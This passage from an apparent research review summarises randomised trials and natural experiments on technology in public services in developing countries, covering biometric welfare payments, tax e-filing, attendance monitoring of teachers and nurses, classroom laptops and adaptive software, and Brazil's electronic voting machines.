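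The reform might have led village officials to steal more, because fewer higher officials would be taking a share of what they stole. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested it by lottery across 195 blocks (local subdistricts) with 33 million people, from September 2012 to March 2013.

Spending fell by 24 percent, while a separate household survey found no fall in work, wages or projects. The researchers matched more than six million names in the scheme's records against a census of 34 million people, and found 5 percent fewer single-worker households in the reformed areas that were on the payroll but not in the census. The median wealth that the scheme's officials had to declare was 14 percent lower in those areas. None of these measures is conclusive alone, and one of the researchers had run the state department that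 designed the reform, but it would be hard to explain all of them without a fall in theft.

Workers in Bihar earned no more under the reform. They also waited longer for their pay, because most village officials lacked the computers or skills to enter the data themselves. The officials took it in batches to an operator at the block office, and then had to enter it again in the scheme's public database. A plausible reason why the money went to the treasury in Bihar but to workers in Andhra Pradesh is that Bihar had plenty of unspent funds. The capacity of local offices to organise projects limited the scheme there, and faster transfers did not raise that capacity.

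States across India adopted similar systems between 2012 and 2015. Banerjee and colleagues compared districts that switched at different times and estimate that spending on labour fell by 19 percent and stayed lower for several years, so officials did not quickly find a way round the system. The fall is close to the Bihar figure, even though the states have very different administrations. But spending data alone can't distinguish a drop in theft from a drop in the amount of work done.

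### Filing, finding and valuing

Officials can extract money when they handle taxes, much as they can when they handle payments to citizens. Firms in Tajikistan used to submit a tax declaration in person every month. In *Using Technology to Improve Governance*, Okunogbe and Pouliquen describe these visits as costly for firms and as opportunities for officials to extract money. They ran a trial of electronic filing, which replaces the visits. The trial had three groups, according to the World Bank's *Introducing of Electronic Tax Filling in Tajikistan* (2019). The control group got only general training on tax, a second group learned how to file electronically, and a third also had help getting started.

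Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, found that electronic filing cut the time firms spent on taxes by 40 percent. Firms that had looked likely to evade tax paid twice as much tax as before, while firms that had looked honest paid fewer bribes and seem to have paid less tax. The researchers suggest that officials had been letting evaders off and pressing the others for money.

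Total revenue may barely change when one group's payments double and another's fall, even though the tax has become much fairer. This finding depends on correctly sorting firms into likely evaders and others. Firms no longer met with the official, but the tax office still needed working software and some way to act on false declarations. Firms also needed enough skill to file, which is why the trial offered them training.

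Many local governments in Ghana could not find the people who owed them property tax. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 5,000 officials in 216 local governments and concluded in *Improving local government tax collection capacity* that a lack of technology was a root cause of low revenue. Governments that use more technology do bill and collect more, but they may simply be better run. The researchers therefore tested the technology within one municipality, La Nkwantanang Madina according to IGC's *The promise and pitfall of technology*, by using a lottery to decide which collectors got tablets that helped them locate properties. The sample covered 8,120 homes and businesses, according to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

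Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, report that collectors with the technology delivered 27 percent more bills and collected 103 percent more money. This implies that revenue per delivered bill rose by about 60 percent, so better directions can't be the whole explanation. The collectors used the time they saved to learn which households were able and willing to pay, and went back to those.

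The technology helped officials, who still relied heavily on their own judgement. Collectors still met owners, and Dzansi and colleagues' results suggest that bribes rose along with revenue, as one would expect if knowing who has money also helps collectors who want bribes. It isn't clear that honest taxpayers benefited, since collectors concentrated on people inclined to pay and presumably spent less time on those who refused. Because the trial took place in a single large municipality, it can't show whether the weakest local governments would have gained more or less.

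J-PAL's *The Evidence Effect* reports that in an evaluation J-PAL funded in Senegal, an algorithm valued properties more accurately than officials did and avoided potential bias. Such an algorithm uses properties whose value is already known to predict a building's value from recorded features, such as its size and location. *The Evidence Effect* also reports that a simple machine-learning model gave accurate and cheap valuations in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

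Accuracy matters especially to poorer owners. Suppose the tax is 1 percent, and officials assess a house worth 100,000 dollars at 50,000 but one worth 10,000 at its full value. The rich owner then pays 0.5 percent of the house's real value, and the poor one pays 1 percent. Applying the same formula to both houses would correct that, but it would raise money only if the government also sent out the bills and made people pay them, and Ghana's municipalities failed at those steps. The model also needs records to learn from, and J-PAL notes that many poor countries' governments have reliable information on only a small share of their taxpayers.

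### The capacity a bypass needs

As in Kremer's chain of tasks, the gain from bypassing one step depended on the steps around it. Andhra Pradesh took the cash out of local officials' hands, so the bank's agent paid workers directly. In Jharkhand the dealer stayed between the government and the customer, so the machine mostly gave the government better information about a dealer who could still cheat. Bihar's software removed two layers of approval but gave village officials more typing. These are all digital systems for welfare payments in one country, and differences in design explain their results at least as well as differences in local capacity do.

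A successful bypass depends less on thousands of village offices and more on a few people at the centre. That is a form of substitution, because a state may be able to hire fifty good engineers and contract managers when it can't make fifty thousand local officials honest. But the state still has to find those few people. Andhra Pradesh began its project in 2006. By late 2009 the banks responsible for 8 of its 23 districts had made very little progress, and the government gave their contracts to banks that had done well elsewhere. The trial took place in those eight districts, after the state had solved the main problems in the others, and the share of payments that went to people with cards still ranged from 31 percent in one district to nearly all in another.

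The new system for wages cost about $4 million a year in the eight districts, and the researchers estimate that it cut leakage by $38.5 million. Institutional capacity was a bigger obstacle than money, because the system required the ability to write contracts, notice that a contractor was failing and replace it, which is fairly demanding.

The reforms also needed protection from the people who lost by them. In Bihar, officials lobbied against the reform and got it stopped after seven months. The only figures available at the time showed that spending had fallen and payments were late, so the reform seemed to be wrecking the programme. A later household survey showed otherwise and helped persuade the national ministry to adopt a similar system in 2015. Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped Smartcards in 2013 for much the same reason, since local officials passed on every complaint and few of the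 successes. The government kept them partly because the trial had found that about nine in ten users preferred the new system.

In both states, the evidence that saved the reform came from outside researchers with a large survey budget. A government without such partners or the capacity to survey its own citizens would have heard mainly from the officials. This limits how far the trials generalise, because only a reasonably capable administration can run a new system in one set of districts, hold it back from another for two years and let economists measure the results. Muralidharan and colleagues note that outside Andhra Pradesh the system might be harder to build, but payments might also be slower and leakier, leaving more to gain. They don't claim to know which effect would be larger. A state too weak to manage the banks could not find out from a trial, because it would never get as far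 as issuing the cards.

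## Trials of digital monitoring of public workers

Unlike biometric payments and automatic property valuations, which change who carries out a step, a monitoring system leaves the work with the same people and only records whether they did it. A fingerprint reader can show that a nurse arrived at eleven, but the nurse is penalized for lateness only if the record reaches a manager, the manager decides to act on it, and the penalty is carried out.

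Suppose a strict supervisor notices one absence in ten and punishes half of those, or 5 percent of all absences. A machine that records every absence raises that share to 50 percent. A lenient supervisor notices just as many but punishes only one in a hundred of them, so the same machine raises the share from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Punishment becomes ten times as likely in both cases, but it rises by 45 percentage points under the strict supervisor and by less than one point under the lenient one. In absolute terms, then, monitoring should amplify an office's existing will and ability to enforce the rules. Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning in six trials in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

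### Cameras and pay

Seva Mandir, an Indian charity, runs small informal schools in villages in Rajasthan's Udaipur district. Each school has one teacher, so it closes when the teacher is absent. In 2003 the charity randomly chose 57 schools and gave their teachers cameras. A pupil took time-stamped photographs of the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as worked if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for ten or fewer days' work, and 50 more for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools continued to earn a flat 1,000 rupees a month. The charity reminded the comparison teachers that it could dismiss them for poor attendance, but it dismissed no one.

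*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) measured teacher attendance through unannounced monthly visits. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21 percent of the time in schools with cameras and 42 percent in the other schools. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Attendance rose by 24 percentage points among teachers who scored below the median on a skills test and by 15 points among the rest, bringing both groups to 78 percent. Substitution would produce this pattern, although the evidence concerns individual teachers within one well-run charity.

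The charity could not test cameras without the bonus, but the pay rule gave the researchers another way to separate their effects. A teacher who had worked only five days by the 21st of the month could no longer earn a bonus that month, although the camera was still there. Attendance among such teachers jumped on the first day of the next month, when the count restarted, but not among teachers who had already been earning the bonus. This is good evidence that the money mattered. The researchers also used the camera schools' records to model how teachers decide whether to work. With the bonus set to zero, the model predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same as the actual figure in the comparison schools. The conclusion that daily photographs alone did almost nothing depends on this model.

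A formula calculated the teachers' pay from photographs, so no manager had to decide what to do about a particular absence. These teachers worked on short contracts and lacked the political power of government teachers, so the scheme was also easier to impose on them than it would have been on civil servants.

### Supervisors who excused absence

Seva Mandir then worked with the government to monitor nurses at village health posts in the same district. The nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a locked machine that printed the date and time. Under rules announced in February 2006, a nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended after a second such month. The charity collected the registers, but government health centres decided which absences were legitimate and paid the salaries.

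Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, checked the posts with surprise visits. At single-nurse posts monitored on Mondays, nurses were present on 59 percent of Monday visits from May to October 2006, against 30 percent at comparison posts. From November to the following June, Monday attendance was 43 percent in both groups. The early difference has a standard error of about 15 points, so its true size is uncertain.

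The registers help explain the decline in attendance. They show more "exempt days", when nurses were supposedly doing surveys or immunisation work in the field, and more reports of broken machines, but no rise in recorded absence. Some machines appeared to have been thrown at a wall. Nurses could break a machine by themselves, but they needed the health centre's cooperation to keep claiming exempt days.

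Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the health administration had undermined its own scheme. The district head had proposed the penalties, but the nurses complained to the health officials. Openly cancelling a rule so lenient that nurses had to come to work only half the time would have been embarrassing. Exempting nurses let the officials comply on paper and left the district head no grounds for disciplining anyone. Villagers put little pressure on the officials, since most had already turned to private healers and doctors. Even open posts had, on average, fewer than one patient at any given time.

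The teacher and nurse trials involved the same charity, district and basic idea. The main difference was who made the final decision on pay, although the nurses also differed in being government employees, some of them with tenure. The health centres understood the records well enough to get around them, so the tool did not fail for lack of technical skill.

In Karnataka, a richer state in southern India, the government designed and paid for its own scheme. It put fingerprint readers in 140 of 322 rural clinics, chosen at random, and a mobile phone sent the records to the state capital. Doctors had been present at only 36 percent of surprise visits. The state planned to deduct unexplained absences from staff's paid leave, which mattered to them because they could exchange unused days for cash.

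The deductions practically never happened. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017), in *The devil is in the details*, found problems at almost every step:

| Step | What happened in Karnataka |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The device and phone were both working at 66 percent of surprise visits |
| Report | About half of the clinics' doctors had received the previous month's attendance report |
| Decision | Local health officers approved almost every request for an exemption |
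| Penalty | Officers made no real effort to deduct leave |
| Behaviour | Nurses, technicians and pharmacists came more often, but doctors did not |

To deduct a day of the more valuable kind of leave, the officer had to send a memo, wait for an explanation, use up the employee's other leave, give written notice and wait for another reply. The request then went to a director outside the department running the scheme and on to the state's accountants. These rules covered every civil servant in the state, so the health officials could not change them on their own. The system also shut down temporarily when the government forgot to pay its phone bill.

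These were failures of capacity, but officials were also reluctant to punish doctors. Local officers expected a doctor to be present 16 days a month and a nurse 23 or 24. When asked to rank their clinics, they gave rankings unrelated to attendance. Senior officials worried that strict enforcement would drive doctors into private practice, and a fifth of the clinics already had a vacancy for a doctor. The worry had some basis, since monitored doctors and nurses were less satisfied with their jobs even though no one had penalised them. The government chose not to extend the scheme, which saved taxpayers millions of dollars, according to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*.

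### Which managers act

Health inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan, must visit every rural clinic in their area at least once a month. The provincial government replaced their paper forms with a smartphone app in 18 of 35 districts, chosen at random. The app added the time, location and staff photographs to each report and sent it to an online dashboard for senior district officials. In *Data and policy decisions*, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) found that inspections had roughly doubled after six months, but found no clear evidence that staff attendance also rose.

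The researchers then changed the senior officials' dashboard to highlight a clinic in red if an inspector had found three or more staff absent. They did not disclose this threshold. Clinics with two absent staff were otherwise much like clinics with three, so comparing them shows the effect of the highlighting. Callen and colleagues report that it raised doctors' attendance by 75 percent. The dashboard had already included the information, but busy officials needed help to notice it.

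The response also seems to have depended on which officials saw the data. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2024), in *Personalities and Public Sector Performance*, gave officials questionnaires about traits such as conscientiousness. Highlighting a clinic raised doctors' attendance there by 40 points more under a senior official who scored one standard deviation above average than under an average one. This estimate comes from only 106 clinics, and its margin of error runs from 1 to 79 points. Inspectors with higher scores also responded more to the app, though this result did not hold when the researchers counted inspections over one month instead of two. These findings lean towards amplification, because the tool had the largest effect where managers were already conscientious. But personalities were not randomly assigned, so some other quality of the same people could explain the difference.

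The app's effects may also depend on politics. In *The Political Economy of Health Worker Absence*, an early account of the same trial, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2013) found that the effects were concentrated in districts with competitive elections. Doctors who personally knew their local member of parliament were present at an average of 0.7 of three surprise visits, compared with 1.3 for other doctors. Doctors with a friend in parliament probably worry less about being flagged on a dashboard.

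### Measurement without punishment

In Karnataka, the attendance of nurses, technicians and pharmacists rose by 7 percentage points from 40 percent although nobody deducted their leave, so recording attendance can change behaviour without a penalty. Nurses told Dhaliwal and Hanna they had started taking earlier buses. The hours in which a clinic had at least one doctor or nurse present did not increase, which suggests that nurses came more often when the doctor was there to see them. The researchers think nurses feared looking delinquent to their superiors. Nurses also had more to lose than doctors, since most nursing students the researchers met preferred government jobs to private ones.

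A trial in the Indian state of Telangana answers the discouraging cases more directly. In 2018 the state was transferring nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. Officials in randomly chosen areas were told that callers would phone farmers to check how well the programme was working. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, found that this reduced the number of farmers who did not get their money by 7.8 percent. The monitoring cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered, according to the World Bank's *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring Impact Evaluation 2018* (2025). The officials worked in an ordinary bureaucracy, and no charity calculated their pay.

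The result is real, but delivering a payment is easier to monitor than daily attendance. Farmers know whether the money came, so officials couldn't hide a failure by breaking the measuring device or asking a friendly supervisor for an exempt day. Delivering a payment also demands less of officials than coming to work every morning for years, and the state badly wanted the money delivered. The programme was new, so officials had little time to learn whether they would face consequences for a bad result. Telangana was part of Andhra Pradesh until 2014, so it shared the administrative history behind the Smartcards.

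The effect was modest too. If 20 percent of farmers would otherwise have received no payment, a fall of 7.8 percent leaves 18.4 percent still without one. The calls were an excellent use of money because they cost so little compared with the sums at stake. They might achieve much less where officials profit from withholding a payment, but the trial can't show whether they would.

Performance information also improved service in Bangladesh's land offices without a formal penalty. Citizens apply to these offices to update land records, and the government allows 45 working days for each application. Mattsson (2025), in *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption*, used data from the existing online application system to send monthly scorecards on delays to officials and their supervisors. The trial covered more than a million applications at 311 offices, according to J-PAL's *The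 Effect of Bureaucrat Performance Scorecards on Service Delivery and Bribes*. The scorecards raised the share of applications processed on time by 11 percent, or about six percentage points, from 56 percent in the control group. The International Growth Centre notes that no explicit reward or penalty depended on the scores.

### What the measure left out

Faster service did not reduce bribery in Bangladesh, even though some people pay bribes to avoid waiting. Officials who were already performing well took more in bribes after the scorecards began. Mattsson suggests that officials normally limit their bribe-taking to protect their reputations, and that a good scorecard improves an official's reputation, making it safer to ask for bribes. On this account, the scorecards gave officials more power over the public, as well as giving supervisors more power over officials.

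In Karnataka, mothers near the monitored clinics reported babies who were 67 grams heavier on average, and the share of babies below 2,500 grams fell by 4.6 percentage points from 17.7 percent. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that more time with nurses helped. The same mothers paid more for their deliveries and knew less about the benefits the state owed them. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the burden of monitoring by charging patients extra and keeping benefits for themselves.

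Punjab's app could verify that an inspector had visited a clinic and that the doctor was there at the time, but not that the doctor came on other days. In about 13 percent of cases, the doctor was absent for both of the researchers' surprise visits during the trial but present at every official inspection. The obvious explanation is that the inspector phoned ahead. A few such cases could arise by chance, but probably not most of them, since the median clinic had 12 official inspections.

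The teachers in Rajasthan did not cut corners in this way. When visitors arrived unannounced at an open school, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as teachers without them. Once a teacher has walked to the school and the children are there, teaching them takes little extra effort. An attendance record is a better guide to the performance of a teacher than of a land official, who can finish the paperwork on time and still demand a bribe.

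### How the effects changed over time

| Programme | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and pay, Rajasthan | Attendance up 21 points over 30 months | Up 11 points after four years |
| Time stamps, Udaipur (posts with one nurse) | Up 28 points in the first six months | Up 3 points in the next eight, which could easily be chance |
| Fingerprints, Karnataka | Fairly steady for ten months | Smaller in the last survey, though possibly by chance |
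| Inspectors' app, Punjab | Inspections up 104 percent after six months | Up 44 percent after a year, not statistically significant |

The Telangana and Bangladesh results are averages and can't show whether those effects would have lasted.

The effect lasted longest in Rajasthan, where the charity kept paying teachers based on the photographs. Even so, attendance in the camera schools fell to 72 percent, while attendance in the comparison schools rose slightly to 61 percent. In Udaipur, second nurses on yearly contracts kept their gains longer than regular nurses did, perhaps because they feared losing their jobs, but their advantage had also disappeared by July 2007.

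Karnataka's scheme weakened after the official who introduced it left and a quick succession of replacements took less interest. In Punjab, Callen and colleagues found that the app's extra effect on inspectors with higher personality scores persisted for about a year while the average effect faded. If that is right, the average declined mainly because the other inspectors went back to their old habits.

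Because the effects of monitoring can fade, a short trial can overstate them. Researchers who left Udaipur in October 2006 would have reported that a simple machine had nearly doubled nurses' attendance. The researchers' presence can also inflate early results. In Karnataka, they helped the government run the system day to day, and the effect shrank at about the time they reduced that help, so they may have supplied some of the capacity behind the early gains.

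Seva Mandir eventually responded to the broken machines in Udaipur by requiring nurses, from September 2007, to bring a faulty machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days. The charity had no similar remedy for the exempt days, because only the health centres could refuse them.

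## Trials of computers and software in schools

Attendance checks can bring a teacher to school, but the pupils may still learn little. Many governments have hoped computers would help, and researchers have run randomised trials of them since the early 2000s. Some programmes gave schools little besides machines. Others gave pupils software in place of a lesson or in addition to it, so trials of these programmes come close to testing directly whether a tool can do work that a school does badly.

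### A laptop for every child

A team at the MIT Media Lab announced the One Laptop per Child programme in 2005. It wanted to supply poor countries with a sturdy laptop for $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought 902,000, more than any other country, and sent the first 40,000 to schools in its poorest regions, with solar panels where there was no electricity. The laptops came with 39 programs, including a word processor, puzzles and music software, and about 200 e-books, but no internet access.

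Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 318 rural primary schools 15 months into a programme to supply computers. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but it had no effect on test scores or enrolment.

Teachers may need longer than that to learn to use a new tool, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues followed another 531 schools from the same lottery for ten years in *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024). They pooled eight years of national second-grade exams and ruled out gains above 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 52 percent of it. The share of pupils who advanced to the next grade each year fell by one percentage point from about 87 percent. A later version of the paper, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025),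 reports no significant effects on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school.

A survey four years into the programme helps explain why so little changed. About 63 percent of teachers in the laptop schools had received some training, compared with 28 percent in the control schools, but their computer skills were no better. They used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than the control teachers, who used them for 3.7. Pupils became much better at operating the programme's laptop and perhaps slightly better at using ordinary computers. More of them also used the laptop for entertainment, mostly children from poorer homes. The programme may have made pupils less likely to finish primary school on time, and this effect was concentrated among children whose caregivers had little education. That pattern fits Toyama's argument about motivation, although it could be due to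 chance.

The Peru result fits two explanations equally well. Laptops may amplify a school's existing capacity, of which these poor rural schools had little, or laptops alone may teach nobody anything, in strong schools or weak ones. Distinguishing the two would have required giving the same laptops to good schools too, but this trial covered only schools in the poorest districts.

Two non-randomised studies suggest that hardware can sometimes help. In one by Lakdawala and colleagues, discussed by Cueto and colleagues, exam scores in Peruvian primary schools rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations a year after the schools got an internet connection, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. Poddar, Kashyap and Rotondi (2024), in *Access to Technology and Secondary Educational Outcomes*, found strong gains in reading and maths from free laptops for government school students in Tamil Nadu, in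 southern India. The students used the laptops in place of private tuition, so they may already have been keen to study and lacked only the means.

### In place of a lesson, or on top of it

*Complement or Substitute?* (Linden, 2008) reports two trials of the same maths program in Ahmedabad, India. The program let pupils practise what their teacher had covered in class. In one trial, pupils used it during the school day in place of some of their usual teaching, and in the other they used it after school. According to J-PAL, the trials involved 2,156 pupils in 60 schools run by the charity Gyan Shala.

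Pupils who used the program in place of teaching time scored 0.57 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 28th percentile. Pupils who used it in addition to their normal teaching had no such loss.

The effect of replacing a lesson with software is what the software teaches in that time minus what the teacher would have taught. Gyan Shala's teachers evidently taught more in an hour than the program did. In a school where the teacher was often absent, the same program might have taught more. Software that replaces lessons could therefore narrow the gap between schools partly by making good ones worse, and a government that installed it everywhere would do some harm. Software used in addition to lessons only has to teach children more than they would have learned in their free time.

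In Vadodara, another city in Gujarat, the state government had given each municipal primary school four computers. A charity used them to give every fourth-grade child two hours a week of shared computer time, as Banerjee, Duflo and Linden describe in *Computer-assisted learning*. The children played games that practised maths from the first three grades. That level was about right for them, since J-PAL reports that only 19.5 percent of the city's third-graders could answer questions on first-grade maths.

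In *Remedying Education*, Banerjee, Cole and colleagues (2007) found that software raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations in the first year, with slightly larger gains among the weakest pupils, and by 0.47 over the whole programme. They also tested hiring young women to teach children who had fallen behind. This raised average scores by 0.28, mostly through large gains among the weakest pupils, so software was not the only way to reach those children. A year after both programmes ended, the gains had faded to about 0.10.

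Four shared computers per school in Vadodara achieved far more than a laptop for every child in Peru. The Vadodara programme had maths games at the children's own level and a charity to organise the sessions, but the trial can't show how much each contributed. De Barros (2023) lists it among the many trials in which study time, the teacher's share of the teaching and the method of instruction all changed together.

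### How adaptive software works

The games in Vadodara suited most of the class because most of the children were behind. Adaptive software chooses the level for each child separately. The best-studied example is Mindspark, made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives.

A pupil first takes a diagnostic test that adjusts to the answers. If a girl in grade 8 gets a grade 6 question on fractions wrong, the test gives her an easier one, and keeps moving up or down until her answers settle at, say, grade 4. The software then gives her exercises at about that level, quickly shows her whether she was right, and moves on to harder material as she improves. This doesn't require generative AI, because each exercise is labeled with its grade level and the software only has to choose the next one.

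In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) used Mindspark's diagnostic test to show why this might matter in government schools in Rajasthan. The average grade 8 pupil did maths at a grade 4 level, and levels ranged from grade 2 to grade 8. Most of the variation (79 percent in maths) was between pupils in the same classroom. Most of the class therefore can't use a lesson that follows the grade 8 textbook, and even a very good teacher would struggle to teach seven levels at once.

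In the control group, which had only ordinary lessons, pupils who started further ahead learned more. These lessons amplified the pupils' initial differences without any technology, because the textbook suited those who had kept up with it.

Tools aimed at pupils who are behind can help them and still show no effect on average. De Barros, Ganimian and Venkatachalam (2021) studied 4,461 pupils in Indian private schools who were already using maths software. In one part of the trial, some pupils could move straight on after finishing a unit, while others had to complete practice exercises first. After six months, the extra practice had made no difference to the average pupil, but pupils who had started with low scores did 0.14 standard deviations better than similar pupils without it.

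### Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan

Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian first tested Mindspark in Delhi, in after-school centres set up for the purpose. Over 4.5 months, pupils who won a place by lottery gained 0.37 standard deviations more in maths and 0.23 more in Hindi than those who did not. These are very large effects, but the conditions were favourable. The pupils had volunteered, the time was extra, the centres had their own staff, and only 314 pupils took part. The programme cost $180 per pupil a year.

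Muralidharan and Singh then tried the software inside ordinary government schools, with 40 schools using it and 40 as controls. Pupils spent six periods a week in a computer lab, which replaced 25 to 50 percent of their usual maths and Hindi lessons. Children shared computers in pairs where there weren't enough. Each school got laptops with long-lasting batteries, because of power cuts, and a local assistant, paid about $150 a month, who kept the machines running and helped children log in.

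After 18 months, pupils in these schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.20 ahead in Hindi. Pupils in the control schools had gained 0.47 and 0.31 over the same period, so the software raised the rate of learning by about half in maths and two thirds in Hindi. The gains differed between younger and older pupils:

| Grades | Extra gain in maths | As a share of the control group's gain | Extra gain in Hindi | As a share of the control group's gain |
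|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.15 | 22% | 0.20 | 53% |
| 6–8 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.15 | 65% |

The differences in absolute gains between age groups could be due to chance. The relative gain in maths was much larger for older pupils, partly because older pupils in the control group were learning so little.

Much the same happened within each grade. Muralidharan and Singh divided pupils into fifths by baseline score and found similar absolute gains in every fifth, except that weaker pupils seem to have gained more in Hindi by the second year. So the software left the absolute gap between pupils roughly where it would have been, and that gap was still widening. But weaker pupils learn less from ordinary lessons, so the same gain was a larger proportion of what they would otherwise have learned.

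Weak pupils should lose less than strong ones by missing a textbook lesson, so if both groups gained equally overall, the strong pupils probably learned somewhat more from the software itself. Weaker pupils improved more on easy questions, while stronger pupils, at least in maths, improved more on hard ones.

The software had no significant effect on official exam results, despite the extra learning. In the second year, over 97 percent of the maths questions that Mindspark gave to grade 8 pupils were below grade 8 level. A pupil who moves from grade 3 to grade 5 level has learned a great deal but will still fail a grade 8 exam. In Delhi, only the top third of pupils did better in their school exams. A ministry that judged Mindspark by those exams would have concluded that it amplified existing differences. Muralidharan and Singh's tests, which covered the whole range of levels, showed gains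 for everyone.

### Time, teachers and the person in the lab

The software in Rajasthan seems to have taught more per hour than the lessons it replaced, unlike the program in Ahmedabad. Extra time could explain part of the Rajasthan result, because many schools rearranged their timetables to make up some of the lost lessons. But in the upper grades, learning rose by much more than the roughly 25 percent increase in total time on maths and Hindi. The effects were also nearly identical in classes whose total time matched that of the paired control school.

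Muralidharan and Singh also review other attempts to bring software or video into ordinary lessons, most of which had poor results. Khan Academy's online maths lessons had no significant effect in a large Brazilian programme, and a mixture of online and classroom teaching lowered scores in India. In Pakistan, video lessons raised scores when the programme also trained and involved the teachers, and lowered them when it didn't. The payment reforms often aimed to bypass officials, but lessons still depend on teachers, who keep order, answer questions and decide whether the class goes to the lab at all.

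In Rajasthan, this help could be basic. Teachers were in the lab in only about half of the observations, yet 90 percent of the computers were in use for the right subject, presumably because the assistant was there. The assistants had no training in maths or Hindi. The software supplied the scarce skill of teaching pupils at many levels at once. It needed someone to supervise and keep the laptops working, and such people are much easier to find.

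The programme tested that need in its third year by sharing each assistant among three or four schools to save money. Use of the software fell to about half its previous level. The people running the programme saw this in the usage records and worked with the schools to fix it, and use recovered within a few months. The records did more good than the attendance reports in Karnataka because somebody acted on them. Over the year, use was about 15 percent lower, and the yearly gain from the software fell from 0.14 to 0.10 standard deviations in maths and from 0.12 to 0.07 in Hindi. The smaller gains could be due to chance, and these estimates don't come directly from the lottery, but pupils seem to have learned as much per hour on the software as before.

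Educational Initiatives picked 80 schools for this trial that had the infrastructure for a computer lab. They belonged to a type that is larger and better equipped than the state's stand-alone primary schools. The software helped weak pupils in these schools at least as much as strong ones. It could still amplify inequality between schools if it never reaches those without a suitable room, electricity or a head teacher willing to rewrite the timetable. This happened on a small scale with the idle computer labs that Warschauer saw in California.

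By 2024–25, Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools with over 266,000 pupils. Its cost had fallen to about $25 per pupil a year by the end of the trial. It is less clear how well a state could run such a programme without Educational Initiatives to monitor usage records and follow up with schools. Andhra Pradesh has launched an adaptive learning programme in its schools, and a randomised trial of it, registered as *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India*, is due to end in March 2027.

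## Natural experiments, project records and comparisons between countries

Most governments introduce new systems without assigning them at random, but some of these cases still make good natural experiments. Three of the best concern voting, mobile money and public contracts.

### Voting by number in Brazil

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for a state legislator by writing a name or a five-digit number on a paper ballot. The ballot had only written instructions, and 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. Choosing was hard even for literate voters, since São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for the state legislature in 1998. Officials discarded about a quarter of all votes because the ballots were blank or matched no candidate.

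The electronic machine that replaced the paper ballot has a small screen and a keypad like a telephone's. When the voter types a number, the screen shows the candidate's name, party and photograph, and the voter confirms the choice or starts again. If no candidate has that number, the machine displays a warning. The national electoral court mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the machine's head designer later called the fall in wasted votes a surprise.

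In 1998, Brazil's electoral court did not have enough electronic voting machines for everyone, so it sent them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. Towns with 40,000 and 41,000 voters are much alike, and no town could have adjusted its numbers to qualify, because the court announced the cutoff in 1998 but used registrations from 1996. This method, called regression discontinuity, treats towns close to the cutoff as if they had been assigned machines at random.

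At the cutoff, the share of votes that were valid jumped by about 12 percentage points, from 78 percent. There was no such jump in 1994, when every town voted on paper, or in 2002, when every town had machines, so a hidden difference between the two groups of towns is an unlikely explanation. Towns with more illiteracy gained more:

| Towns near the cutoff | Valid votes on paper | Gain from machines | Valid votes with machines |
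|---|---|---|---|
| Illiteracy above the median | 76% | 15 points | 91% |
| Illiteracy below the median | 80% | 9 points | 89% |

The towns that started four points behind finished slightly ahead, which is substitution by either measure of the gap. The difference between the two gains is only just convincing, since chance would produce one as large 5 to 9 percent of the time. Still, one would expect this result from a machine that takes over a single step, because these voters knew whom they wanted and had trouble only with the writing.

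However, the machine replaced the voters' capacity, and the electoral court had considerable capacity of its own. According to NDI, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, the idea came almost entirely from inside the court, which had already computerised voter registration and the totalling of results. The court also judges electoral disputes (International IDEA, *Varieties of Electoral Integrity Risk*, 2023), so it controlled most of what the change required.

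Fujiwara also asked whether the new votes changed policy. A state with 70 percent of its voters in towns above the cutoff made most of its switch in 1998, while a state with 30 percent made most of it in 2002. Health spending grew faster in the first kind of state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002, as expected if the machines mattered. Fujiwara estimates that they raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies with low birth weight fell by half a percentage point from 7.7 percent. The share did not change among better-educated mothers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the votes themselves because it comes from only 27 states, but some other cause would have had to reverse direction at the same election to produce the pattern.

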